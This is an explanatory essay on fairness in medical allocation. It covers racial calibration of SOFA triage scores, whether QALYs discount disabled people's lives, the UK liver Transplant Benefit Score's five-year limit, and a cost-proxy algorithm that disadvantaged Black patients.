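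Unlike the studies of SOFA alone, this one found no clear sign that the score was less accurate for Black patients. Discrimination was 0.76 for Black patients and 0.78 for white patients, and a standard test showed no significant calibration error in either group. With only 79 Black patients, though, the test could easily have missed an error. Riviello and colleagues suggest that Black patients ranked lower because they arrived sicker. About 72 per cent of them had Covid-19, compared with 32 per cent of white patients.

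One objection to the score is that people who are sicker because of poor housing, risky jobs or years without good medical care also lose their place in the queue. If this is right, a more accurate score would not help. Defenders of the score can reply that a hospital in a crisis cannot undo those causes, and that ignoring the chance of survival would lead to more deaths in every group.

Kidney disease shows how the two faults can overlap. In the Yale data, 16 per cent of Black patients and 7.5 per cent of white patients had advanced kidney disease, although the Black patients were younger. As with other chronic conditions, the score overstates these patients' risk only to the extent that they get more extra points for creatinine than their added risk justifies. Where the added risk is real, the hospital has to decide whether it should lower a patient's priority.

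### Two guidelines, two sets of patients

The rest of a triage protocol can matter as much as its SOFA score. Wunsch, Hill and colleagues applied two well-known guidelines to 40,439 past admissions of patients on ventilators in *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (2020). New York's guideline excludes people with conditions that cause almost immediate death and ranks the rest by SOFA score. The other, by the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo, also takes survival after discharge into account, so it adds points for long-term illnesses such as dementia and chronic lung disease.

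New York's guideline gave the lowest priority to 8.9 per cent of admissions, and White and Lo's gave it to 4.3 per cent. Only 655 admissions, or 1.6 per cent, were ranked lowest by both, and 1,434 of those ranked lowest by New York's were in White and Lo's top band. Of the patients ranked lowest by New York's guideline, 39 per cent survived to leave hospital, compared with 56 per cent of those ranked lowest by White and Lo's. New York's was better at identifying people who would die in hospital, as expected from its narrower aim. Both put slightly more non-white patients in the lowest band, but New York's did not single out Black patients.

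The timing of the measurements also affected scores. When Wunsch and colleagues used each patient's worst measurements from the first day instead of the first available ones, 18.6 per cent of scores changed by 2 points or more, which is at least as large as the correction Miller and colleagues calculated for race.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Recalibration is appropriate when a score misjudges a group's risk. The most direct method is to set different cutoffs by race, but Hermsen and colleagues argue that a triage score cannot use race for practical, political and legal reasons, and that researchers should correct the underlying prediction instead. One way to do that is to add age to the score. This is in tension with the settlements that removed age criteria, although using age to predict survival in hospital is different from favouring the young because they have more years ahead.

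Dropping a component makes sense when most of the error comes from one measurement. Removing creatinine reduces the racial error and may lose little accuracy. *Admission creatinine and outcomes in very elderly critically ill patients* reports that predictive discrimination in this group was 0.79 with or without creatinine. The result may differ in younger patients, and the platelet component would still err in the opposite direction.

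Another option is to separate a patient's usual condition from new organ failure, which would also help patients with long-standing disabilities. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) introduced an updated score, SOFA-2, with instructions for doing this. Its developers validated it on more than three million admissions but did not check it by race, sex or age.

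*Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined the score in 64,015 patients at one Boston hospital. Calibration was similar across the recorded racial groups, but SOFA-2 predicted too few deaths among the oldest patients and among those whose race was missing from the records. Patients with no recorded race made up 14 per cent of the total and died at nearly twice the overall rate, so a fairness check that left them out would have missed the largest error in any racial category.

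If an accurate score ranks deprived people lower, none of these repairs will change that, and the hospital has to change its objective. Miller and colleagues describe reserve systems, which set aside some beds for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each category. Riviello and colleagues suggest considering an equity weight alongside the severity score, which would make some patients count for more in the welfare sum.

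They also tested a lottery, which gives every patient the same chance of a ventilator. In their model it led to 88 extra deaths instead of 76 under the strict cutoff, and 23 instead of 8 under the looser one. The lottery did not consistently reduce deaths among Black patients or any other racial group.

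## Do quality-adjusted life years discount disabled people's lives?

Insurers and health services have to decide which treatments to pay for, and many treatments improve life without prolonging it. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) combines length and quality of life in one measure. Health economists have used it for more than 30 years, and disability groups have opposed it for more than 20. Their main complaint is that an objective built on QALYs gives less weight to saving a disabled person's life. This is arithmetically correct, but people disagree about which decisions it affects, whether it is unjust, and whether any other measure does better.

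### How a disability becomes a number

A QALY calculation needs a quality score for each state of health a patient might be in. *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, describes the usual procedure. First, patients with the condition fill in a questionnaire, most commonly the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In its oldest version, patients choose one of three levels for each, which gives a five-digit code. The code 11111 means full health, while 11223 means no trouble with mobility or self-care, some trouble with usual activities, some pain or discomfort, and extreme anxiety or depression.

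Other people, usually members of the public, then put a value on these codes. In a time trade-off, researchers ask how many years of full health would be as good as a longer period in the health state being valued. If people think 17 years of full health are as good as 20 years of blindness, the score for blindness is 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85. In a standard gamble, people imagine having the condition and being offered a procedure that will either cure them or kill them. If the lowest chance of cure they would accept is 85 per cent, the score is again 0.85. Researchers usually value only some of the codes this way and estimate the rest mathematically. Later studies reuse the results, so the value of a new drug can depend on old interviews with people who have never had the disease.

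The questionnaire's mobility question offers three answers: no problems walking about, some problems, or confined to bed. None of them describes a wheelchair user who gets everywhere without difficulty.

The choice of raters is more controversial. About three-quarters of studies use the general public's preferences, according to a review that the council cites. In one British survey, 24 per cent of people said that needing a wheelchair for the rest of their lives would be worse than death. Disabled people, however, consistently report being about as satisfied with their lives as other people. One study found this even among people with locked-in syndrome, who can move little or none of their body.

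This is good evidence that the public misjudges life with a disability, but it doesn't establish the correct score, because someone can be satisfied with life and still be willing to give up some years for a cure. The public can also underestimate how bad a condition is. Steven Pearson, the president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US nonprofit that assesses the value of drugs, told the council that healthy people may think psoriasis is a mild rash, while patients find it awful.

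A health state that raters consider worse than death scores below 0. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, points out that prolonging the life of someone in such a state then counts as a loss, although most patients in poor health consider their lives well worth living. Ten added years at a score of −0.1 come to −1 QALY. The exclusion lists in triage protocols gave some patients a weight of zero, but with a negative score, the calculated total welfare rises if the patient dies.

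### The same ten years at 0.5 and at 0.9

Suppose a treatment gives ten more years to each of two people who would otherwise die now. One has a disability with a quality score of 0.5, and the other has a score of 0.9.

0.5 × 10 = 5 QALYs
0.9 × 10 = 9 QALYs

The second person's survival therefore counts 1.8 times as much as the first person's. A system that maximizes QALYs would save five people at 0.9 (45 QALYs) rather than eight people at 0.5 (40 QALYs). An insurer that spends up to $100,000 per QALY would pay up to $900,000 to treat the second person but only up to $500,000 to treat the first.

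QALYs can favor disabled people when a treatment improves life without prolonging it. Raising someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years adds 4 QALYs, while someone already at 0.9 could gain at most 1 QALY over the same period, by reaching perfect health.

Both cases follow from one formula:

QALYs gained = (q₁ − q₀) × T + q₁ × A

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality scores without and with treatment, T is the number of years the patient would have lived without treatment, and A is the number of years treatment adds. The first term can be larger when the patient's starting score is low, but the second term is small if the score stays low after treatment.

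Changing who rates life with a disability affects both the value of extending disabled people's lives and the value of curing the disability. Suppose researchers survey people with the disability and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Ten added years are now worth 9 QALYs instead of 5, but a complete cure lasting ten years is worth 1 instead of 5. At a score of 1, the system would value everyone's survival equally but give a cure no value. John, Millum and Wasserman call this the "QALY trap" in *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*.

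Ari Ne'eman, a disability rights advocate whom the council interviewed, would avoid the trap by using separate measures for each condition, such as lung function or pain. An insurer could use these measures to compare two lung drugs, but not to compare a lung drug with a painkiller. Economists use QALYs mainly to make that second kind of comparison.

### Double jeopardy

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Harris's *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Harris accepts using QALYs to choose between treatments for the same patient. But he argues that people who would prefer a short healthy life to a long painful one for themselves have not agreed that a healthier stranger should be saved in their place. He imagines an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, competing for treatment with someone who would get about five years of perfect health. If paraplegia has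 a low enough score, the other patient is treated instead. Harris calls this "double jeopardy" because the victim's first misfortune causes a second.

Harris holds that each life counts for one, so a health service should save as many lives as it can rather than as many life-years. This is an objection to quality scores and also to measures that value everyone's added years equally, because those measures still favor a patient with forty years to live over one with ten.

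*Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (Singer, McKie and colleagues, 1995) defends the QALY with an argument set out in Pomona College's philosophy course notes, *QALYs and the original position*. Singer and colleagues concede that a disabled patient can lose a scarce organ to someone healthier, but add that people in poor health usually have the advantage when a treatment improves quality of life. They argue that self-interested people who did not know who they were going to be would choose a rule that saves whoever has most to gain from surviving.

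The course notes suggest supporting this with expected values. In the ten-year example, suppose you have an even chance of being either patient and only one can be treated. You can expect 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 QALYs if the rule is to save the patient at 0.9, and 0.25 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.5 if the rule is to toss a coin. Your chance of dying is one half under both rules, so caution is no reason to prefer the coin.

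Harris replied that everyone who wants to live has an equal interest in living, so people who did not know their own place in society would have no basis for preferring one patient over another. He also doubted that the method guarantees justice, since such people might still choose something as unjust as slavery.

Another, more practical difficulty is that the calculation works only if ten years with the disability are worth 5 to the person who lives them. If people with the disability would rate their own quality of life at 0.9, both rules give 4.5 and there is no longer an argument for saving the other patient. The philosophical defence therefore depends on the same surveys that disability groups dispute.

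### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to apply these ideas to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It planned to cover more people but fewer treatments. The state ranked more than 700 pairs of conditions and treatments and proposed to pay for the top 587. It used several criteria for the ranking and applied QALYs to some, including quality of life. The National Council on Disability notes that one ranking put capping teeth above removing an appendix, which saves lives.

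The federal government rejected the plan on 3 August 1992, mainly because it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. HHS (1992) objected mainly to quality-of-life data from a telephone survey of Oregon residents. The state's commission had noticed that people who had experienced a health problem rated it as less severe than did people who hadn't. Oregon's lawyers did not deny the bias but argued that it had only a limited effect on the list.

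HHS answered with the state's own statistical analysis, in which replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services at least 30 places, and one service 161 places. The survey therefore had a large influence on the ranking, but the analysis doesn't show that disabled people lost overall, because services could move up as well as down, and low scores raise the value of treatments that improve quality of life.

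The department also objected to adjustments the commissioners had made by hand for "ability to function". It did not object to ranking in general, and told Oregon it could consider the cost of procedures and other disability-neutral factors. HHS approved the plan in March 1993, under the next administration, with a list of 688 treatments, according to Education Week's *State News Roundup* (1993).

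Oregon's health plan had recently confirmed that it was still using QALYs, according to the National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022). Two years later, the state's legislators were considering a ban. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) urged them to pass it.

### Does the measure compare treatments or people?

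Defenders of the QALY often reply that it ranks treatments, not patients. The bioethicist Greg Bognar, whom the National Council on Disability cites, argues that once an insurer covers a treatment, everyone who needs it can have it, disabled or not. Pearson adds that a patient's starting quality of life makes no difference, because raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 counts as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

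This reply is sound when a payer compares treatments for a single condition. Suppose patients with a score of 0.5 could take a drug that adds ten years of life or one that adds eight. The drugs yield 5 and 4 QALYs. The low score halves both totals, so the ten-year drug still ranks first, as the patients would want.

The "treatments, not patients" defence is weaker when a payer compares different conditions, because the patient's end point matters even if the starting point doesn't. In the council's example, Connie and Bill both use wheelchairs, have a score of 0.5 and will live four years without treatment. Each could take a drug that extends this to 20 years. Connie's drug leaves her disability as it is, so she gains 0.5 × 16 = 8 QALYs. Bill's drug also restores him to full health, so he gains 20 − (0.5 × 4) = 18. If the drugs cost the same and the payer can afford only one, it will choose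 Bill's. That is partly reasonable, since Bill's drug does more. But a payer with a fixed limit on cost per QALY may also refuse Connie's drug when no other drug is competing for the money, and then everybody with her condition goes without it. Ne'eman compares the defence to pointing out that people without cystic fibrosis can't get the cystic fibrosis drug either.

The reply fails when an optimizer ranks patients. If two people need the same heart and each would live ten more years with it, the treatment and the added years are identical. If one is still credited with 5 QALYs and the other with 9, the whole difference comes from how their quality of life is rated. In the earlier ventilator example, a patient with a muscle disease lost the machine for the same reason.

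ICER, which uses QALYs in its own drug assessments, accepts a similar limit. Its *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* recommends that laws stop states from using cost per QALY to identify groups for whom a treatment is less cost-effective because of age, severity of illness or existing disability. An algorithm that predicts each patient's QALYs identifies individual patients in the same way.

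### Two studies with opposite results

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that begins in childhood, gradually takes away the ability to walk and shortens life. *Discriminatory Properties of Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues, 2024) used a model published by ICER to find the highest price at which a hypothetical treatment would be cost-effective. It compared 5-year-olds who could still walk with 13-year-olds who no longer could, and assumed that the treatment delayed progression and death by the same amount in both groups. At $150,000 per QALY, the highest acceptable price was 98 per cent lower for the older group. At $100,000 or less per QALY, the treatment was not cost-effective for the older group even if it was free and halted the disease indefinitely.

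*Ethical Implications of Quality-Adjusted Life Year Assessments for Patients with Disabilities* (Klimchak, Sedita and colleagues, 2023), a conference version of the study, put the highest acceptable price for the older group at $260 to $430 a year at the $150,000 limit. That is less than the $550 cost of generic prednisone, an old and cheap steroid.

A treatment can fail a cost-effectiveness test even if the drug is free. *The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a follow-up by Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues (2026), gives figures that show why. In the model, the quality weight falls from 0.64 to 0.21 when patients lose the ability to walk, and later to 0.18. A ten-year pause in the disease gives the 13-year-olds 1.32 more QALYs, after the usual reduction for future benefits. Because these patients live longer, their other medical care costs an extra $193,301.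 At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is worth $132,000, which is about $61,000 less than the extra care costs, before the payer spends anything on the drug.

This result required both a low quality score and high care costs, since any positive score gives added life some value. A score of about 0.32 for both stages in which patients cannot walk would have been enough to break even at $100,000. Many of these patients go to school, write and use computers, so it is reasonable to ask whether 0.21 is right.

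Sedita and colleagues also found that a treatment could justify a higher price if patients died sooner. For the 5-year-olds, a drug that delayed both progression and death yielded 4.62 QALYs, and one that delayed only progression yielded 3.38. At $100,000 per QALY, the highest acceptable price was $18,911 a year for the first drug and $29,338 for the second. With the second drug, some patients died before reaching the most expensive stages of the disease.

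In both Duchenne studies, three of the five authors worked for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells Duchenne drugs and benefits from higher estimates of their value. The other two had consulted for the company. These ties are a reason to ask whether Duchenne is a typical case, but less of a reason to doubt the arithmetic, which uses ICER's inputs and which anyone can check.

By contrast, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* that QALYs do not inherently disadvantage disabled patients in the cases they examined. They worked through five theoretical scenarios in which disabled and nondisabled patients received treatments with various effects on quality of life and survival, then looked for published analyses of rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease that matched the scenarios. In 9 of the 11 analyses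 they found, the disabled group gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or got a treatment that was both better and cheaper than the alternative.

Both results can be true because they depend mainly on different terms of the formula. Arthritis treatments mainly reduce pain and improve function, so most of the gain comes from the first term, which can be larger when the starting score is low. The Duchenne treatments prolong life without restoring the ability to walk, so the older group's gain comes mostly from the second term, which a low score reduces.

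Many treatments both extend life and improve its quality. Suppose a disabled patient has a quality weight of 0.5 and another patient has 0.9. Each has ten years to live, and a treatment gives them both ten more. If it doesn't change their quality of life, they gain 5 and 9 QALYs. If it also raises the disabled patient's weight to 0.7 for all twenty years, that patient gains 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 QALYs, the same as the other patient. With any larger improvement, the disabled patient gains more.

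Ma and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against the claim that QALYs always penalize disabled people, but weak evidence about life-saving care, because it rests on 11 analyses of three diseases for which treatment can improve quality of life a good deal. The chapter *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis and Disability Discrimination* argues that most accusations of discrimination fail or rest on misunderstandings, but that the method may disadvantage disabled people in one kind of case. Ventilators and intensive care beds mostly add years of life, so systems that allocate them are closer to the Duchenne case than to the arthritis one.

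### Three alternatives

Economists have proposed several measures that reduce or remove the discount on disabled people's added years. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, are sceptical of these measures. *Bursting Bubbles?* summarizes their view as saying that every way of allocating health care has some problem, and that reducing one problem creates another. The table applies three of the measures to the ten-year example.

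| Measure | Ten added years at 0.5 | Ten added years at 0.9 | Raising 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Equal value life year (evLY) | 8.51 | 8.51 | 4 |
| Health years in total | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Diminishing returns, as in GRACE (square-root curve) | 7.07 | 9.49 | 2.42 |

**The equal value life year** gives every added year the same value, whatever the patient's health. ICER reports it alongside the QALY. Sedita and colleagues, following ICER's method, used 0.851, the average quality score of the US population:

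evLYs gained = (q₁ − q₀) × T + 0.851 × A

Under this measure, ten added years are worth 8.51 for both patients, and the disabled patient still gets full credit for improvements during years he or she would have lived anyway. When Sedita and colleagues switched to it, the value of the ten-year pause for 13-year-olds with Duchenne rose from below zero to as much as $20,526 a year at a limit of $100,000. At a limit of $50,000, however, a drug that only delayed death still had a negative value, because the measure does not address the cost of care.

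The evLY's main flaw is that it ignores quality of life during the added years. Connie gains 13.6 evLYs and Bill gains 15.6. Bill's cure was worth 10 extra QALYs but is worth only 2 extra evLYs, because it counts in the four years he would have lived anyway but not in the 16 added years. The total can also depend on whether a payer buys the treatment as one drug or two. A drug that adds ten years at a quality of 0.5 is credited with 8.51 evLYs, and a second drug that raises those years to 0.9 is credited with another 4. A single drug that does both is credited with only 8.51.

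Switching from QALYs to evLYs also changes how much payers would spend on different treatments. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson, all ICER employees, calculated in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment* (2023) that a limit of $84,000 per evLY corresponds to $100,000 per QALY. At that limit, a payer would spend up to about $715,000 on ten added years for either patient, instead of $500,000 for one and $900,000 for the other. But it would spend at most $336,000, down from $400,000, on raising somebody's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years, so disabled people who want a better life rather than a longer one would lose out.

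**Health years in total** was an attempt to restore credit for quality. It counts each added year as 1 and then adds any improvement in quality over the patient's whole remaining life:

Health years gained = A + (q₁ − q₀) × (T + A)

Connie gains 16 and Bill gains 26, so his cure is worth 10 again. To get this result, an analyst has to assume a value of q₀ for years when the patient would have been dead without treatment, and nobody can observe that value.

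Health years also give length of life more weight than survey respondents did. Suppose a patient with a quality of 0.5 will soon die without treatment and can choose between ten years at 0.9 and 15 years at 0.5. If the scores reflect the patient's own preferences, the first option is better, by 9 QALYs to 7.5. But the second scores higher in health years, by 15 to 14, and higher still by comparison in evLYs, by 12.8 to 8.5. Either measure can therefore treat two patients more equally and still rank the wrong option first for one of them.

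**Generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE)** starts from the idea that improvements in health matter more to people who have less of it. It replaces the quality score q with a curve U(q) that rises steeply at first and then flattens:

Gain = U(q₁) × (T + A) − U(q₀) × T

The table uses a square root as a simple example of such a curve. Pearson's two improvements are then no longer equal, because going from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth more than 1.5 times as much as going from 0.8 to 0.9. The ratio between the value of the two patients' added years falls from 1.8 to about 1.34. The full method also raises the amount a payer is willing to spend when patients are severely ill or already disabled, which can narrow the gap further.

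GRACE still relies on quality scores from surveys, so it inherits any bias in them. It also needs an estimate of how sharply the curve bends, and that estimate affects who gets treated. If the curve is a cube root instead of a square root, the ratio between the two patients falls to about 1.22, but raising quality from 0.5 to 0.9 for ten years is worth only 1.7 years of full health.

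## How can a convenient prediction target move care from one group to another?

QALYs and the alternatives to them all require a prediction of how long patients will live with and without treatment. When the records don't contain the data for that, designers often predict something easier to obtain, which Narayanan and colleagues call a target-construct mismatch. Such mismatches have moved care from one group to another in at least two deployed systems. A British score for allocating donated livers put older patients ahead of younger ones, and an American score for allocating extra nursing care put white patients ahead of Black patients who were just as ill.

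### How the liver score works

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals an organ service could pursue. It could give a liver to the patient most likely to die without one (need), to the patient likely to live longest with it (utility), or to the patient whose life it would extend the most (benefit). NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the UK, chose benefit. Since March 2018 it has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a national list, ranked by a Transplant Benefit Score.

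Whenever a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the score for each compatible patient from two statistical models:

score = predicted days alive with this liver − predicted days alive without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years, or 1,826 days. If the liver would keep a patient alive for 30 years, the last 25 don't count.

The developers chose five years because those data were "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the original model of survival after transplant used 3,484 operations from 2006 to 2012. The developers extracted the records in July 2014, so they had about eight and a half years of follow-up for the earliest patients and about a year and a half for the latest.

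Researchers later modelled the score using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. The first two rows of the table give the median predictions for two age groups.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Days alive without one | 263 | 861 | −598 |
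| First row minus second | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |
| Median score | 1,317 | 706 | 611 |

The last two rows differ slightly because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. On either measure, the older patients' benefit looks nearly twice as large.

Almost all of that lead comes from the second row, where the two groups differ by 598 days in predicted survival without a transplant. They differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with one, because the model counts only the first five years and most patients of any age survive that long. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, although the developers had presented its estimate of survival after transplant as the main improvement on the previous system.

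The limit also caps younger patients' scores. A patient with a predicted 861 days without a transplant can score at most 1,826 − 861 = 965, even if the operation were certain to give five years of life. Three-quarters of the patients over 60 scored above 1,116.

Older patients may well die sooner without a transplant, but the size of the predicted difference is surprising because the two age groups had the same median severity on three standard measures of liver disease. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. One such bias arises because hospitals used to generally give livers to the sickest patients first. The records therefore don't show how long those patients would have lived without a transplant, and the people left on the list make waiting look safer than it is. The developers tried to correct for this statistically,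 but the correction made the estimates much less certain.

### Lifting the five-year limit

In an invented example, one liver could go to either of two patients. The older patient will live 0.7 years without it and 12 years with it. The younger will live 2.4 years without it and 30 with it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume these lifetimes are certain.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Who gets the liver |
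|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | Older |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.6 | Older |
| 15 | 11.3 | 12.6 | Younger |
| No limit | 11.3 | 27.6 | Younger |

Doubling the limit to ten years does not change the order. As long as both patients would outlive the limit after a transplant, the older patient leads by 1.7 years, because the younger would live that much longer without one. The order reverses only when the limit reaches 13.7 years. Real survival is uncertain, so some older patients would die before ten years and the lead would start to shrink at a lower limit than it does here. Still, adding a few years of follow-up may hardly change a service's ranking.

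Removing the limit would not settle who should get the liver, because the score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, and a patient who misses one liver may be offered another. If a second liver arrives in a year and only the younger patient can wait that long, giving the first to the older patient saves both people instead of one. That is a good argument for prioritizing need, provided the younger patient does receive a later liver.

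The Edinburgh modelling gives reason to doubt this. Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely while their disease was still too mild to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, whereas many younger patients needed very severe disease to reach the same score. Waiting itself also harms patients. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, a patient who received a liver at 39 describes waiting more than three years and being too ill in the last year to work or do much except sleep on the sofa.

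### A warning in 2015 and an error about cancer

PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. Three years before the scheme began, its representative Walmsley (2015) agreed in *new liver offering scheme proposed* that benefit was the best goal in principle. But she objected that a five-year cap "diminishes the benefits for younger patients", because it counts the life they gain over five years instead of over a lifetime.

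The issue became more widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues recount that Meredith learned of the score by accident and that health service staff repeatedly said she would not understand it. She worked out its effect using a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal against it.

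By then the service had already found and addressed a different fault. The waiting-list model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. This lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant for cancer patients, so they rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) drew attention to the problem in The Lancet, in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

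The prediction was possible because the developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. The contradiction appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. According to the methods paper, they were older, with a median age of 58 against 53 for the other patients, but their livers were working much better, with a median bilirubin of 21 against 57.

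The original cancer model was also based on only 660 complete records, compared with 3,859 for the other model. Most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list within two and a half years, so there was little evidence about survival without a transplant after that. The model still had to estimate it for all five years. The predicted curve also changed a great deal depending on which year of registration the developers used as their baseline.

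The service's monitoring committee noticed how few offers cancer patients were getting, and a working group began investigating in November 2019. The group tested 14 versions of the models on the real waiting list from 2018–19 and chose to replace the unreliable survival curves with new ones estimated partly from other registries. The revised score took effect on 4 October 2022. In April 2025, the patient charities were still asking whether the change had worked.

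The revision kept the five-year limit, although the data had improved. The new post-transplant model used operations from 2006 to 2016 and records extracted in April 2021, so the earliest recipients had up to fifteen years of follow-up. Lack of data had been a good reason for the limit in 2014 but was a weaker one by 2021. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how large the effect on younger patients was. Comparing scores by age among equally sick patients, an ordinary part of an audit, would have shown them the size of the effect.

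Patients would have had trouble finding the five-year limit themselves. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor in its section on the score. That section describes the score as a difference in expected survival but does not mention the five-year limit.

### Did the liver score save lives?

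The best evidence for the scheme is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They also found that patients lived longer after joining the list and that survival after transplant did not get worse. Death rates on the list became more equal across age groups, as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Someone who thinks every patient should have the same chance of surviving the wait could count that as a gain in fairness.

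Later figures are less clear. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the worst years may be poor evidence of the score's effect. The score may also not be the only reason for the best years, because the service switched from regional to national sharing at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues think this switch and a better estimate of need explain the fall in deaths.

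The measure of success has the same gap as the score. A count of waiting-list deaths treats a death at 30 and a death at 65 as equal losses. That choice is defensible, but it means deaths could keep falling while the total years of life saved also fell.

The sharpest criticism came from Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that it was "impossible" for patients under 45 to score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three financial years, and another 285 had received them by other routes. One such route is for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which doctors at each transplant centre can give to any suitable patient on their own list.

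The reply disproves "impossible", at least as a general rule. It doesn't show that young adults had as good a chance as others, because it leaves out how many were waiting and how sick they had to become. In the score's first seven and a half years, 2,389 livers went to named patients ranked by it. At that rate, about 950 would have gone to such patients in three years, with young adults receiving around 14 per cent. For comparison, a quarter of adults who joined the list without cancer between 2006 and 2016 were aged 44 or under. These rough figures rule out near-total exclusion but not a moderate disadvantage.

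### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. In their joint response, the charities accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked the service to give more weight to life gained beyond five years and to reconsider how it used age.

PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to the review committee's draft report dated 29 September 2025, shows that the committee instead recommended a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the usual measure of severity. The committee also recommended that age not enter the score as an unadjusted variable, and it called for an appeals process and a calculator for priority scores. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who reported the error about cancer, would lead its implementation.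 The bulletin gave no date for the new scheme, and the October policy still ranked patients by the old score.

If the service follows the draft, it will stop trying to measure benefit rather than measure it over a longer period. Of the two age groups in the Edinburgh data, the five-year score favours the older, and a lifetime score would probably favour the younger. Severity alone would favour neither, since median severity was the same in both. The American and continental European systems that the researchers used for comparison rank patients by severity and did not prioritize them by age.

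Adding quality of life to a score based on need would also move patients up if their lives on the waiting list are miserable, which is the opposite of what disability groups fear from QALYs. PSC Support agrees with the committee that nobody yet has a well-tested way to measure quality of life, so the new score could end up relying on a convenient proxy too.

### Cost in place of illness

The American software that chose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, predicted the cost of each patient's care. This target was even easier to get, because insurers already hold every bill. Sick people also do tend to cost more than healthy ones.

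At the large academic hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the software automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. Black patients had to be sicker to qualify, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions at that cutoff compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The software's score was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had poorer access to care. The score was therefore badly calibrated for illness. A hospital that checked only whether the cost predictions were accurate would have missed this problem.

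To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. When they retrained their own models to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled. The simulated increase is larger because the simulation removes the whole gap in recorded illness at the cutoff, whereas a model with a better target still makes mistakes. A hospital that changed only the target could expect a result closer to that of the retrained models.

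The software's maker confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million insured patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. With that target, Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, but the difference was 84 per cent smaller.

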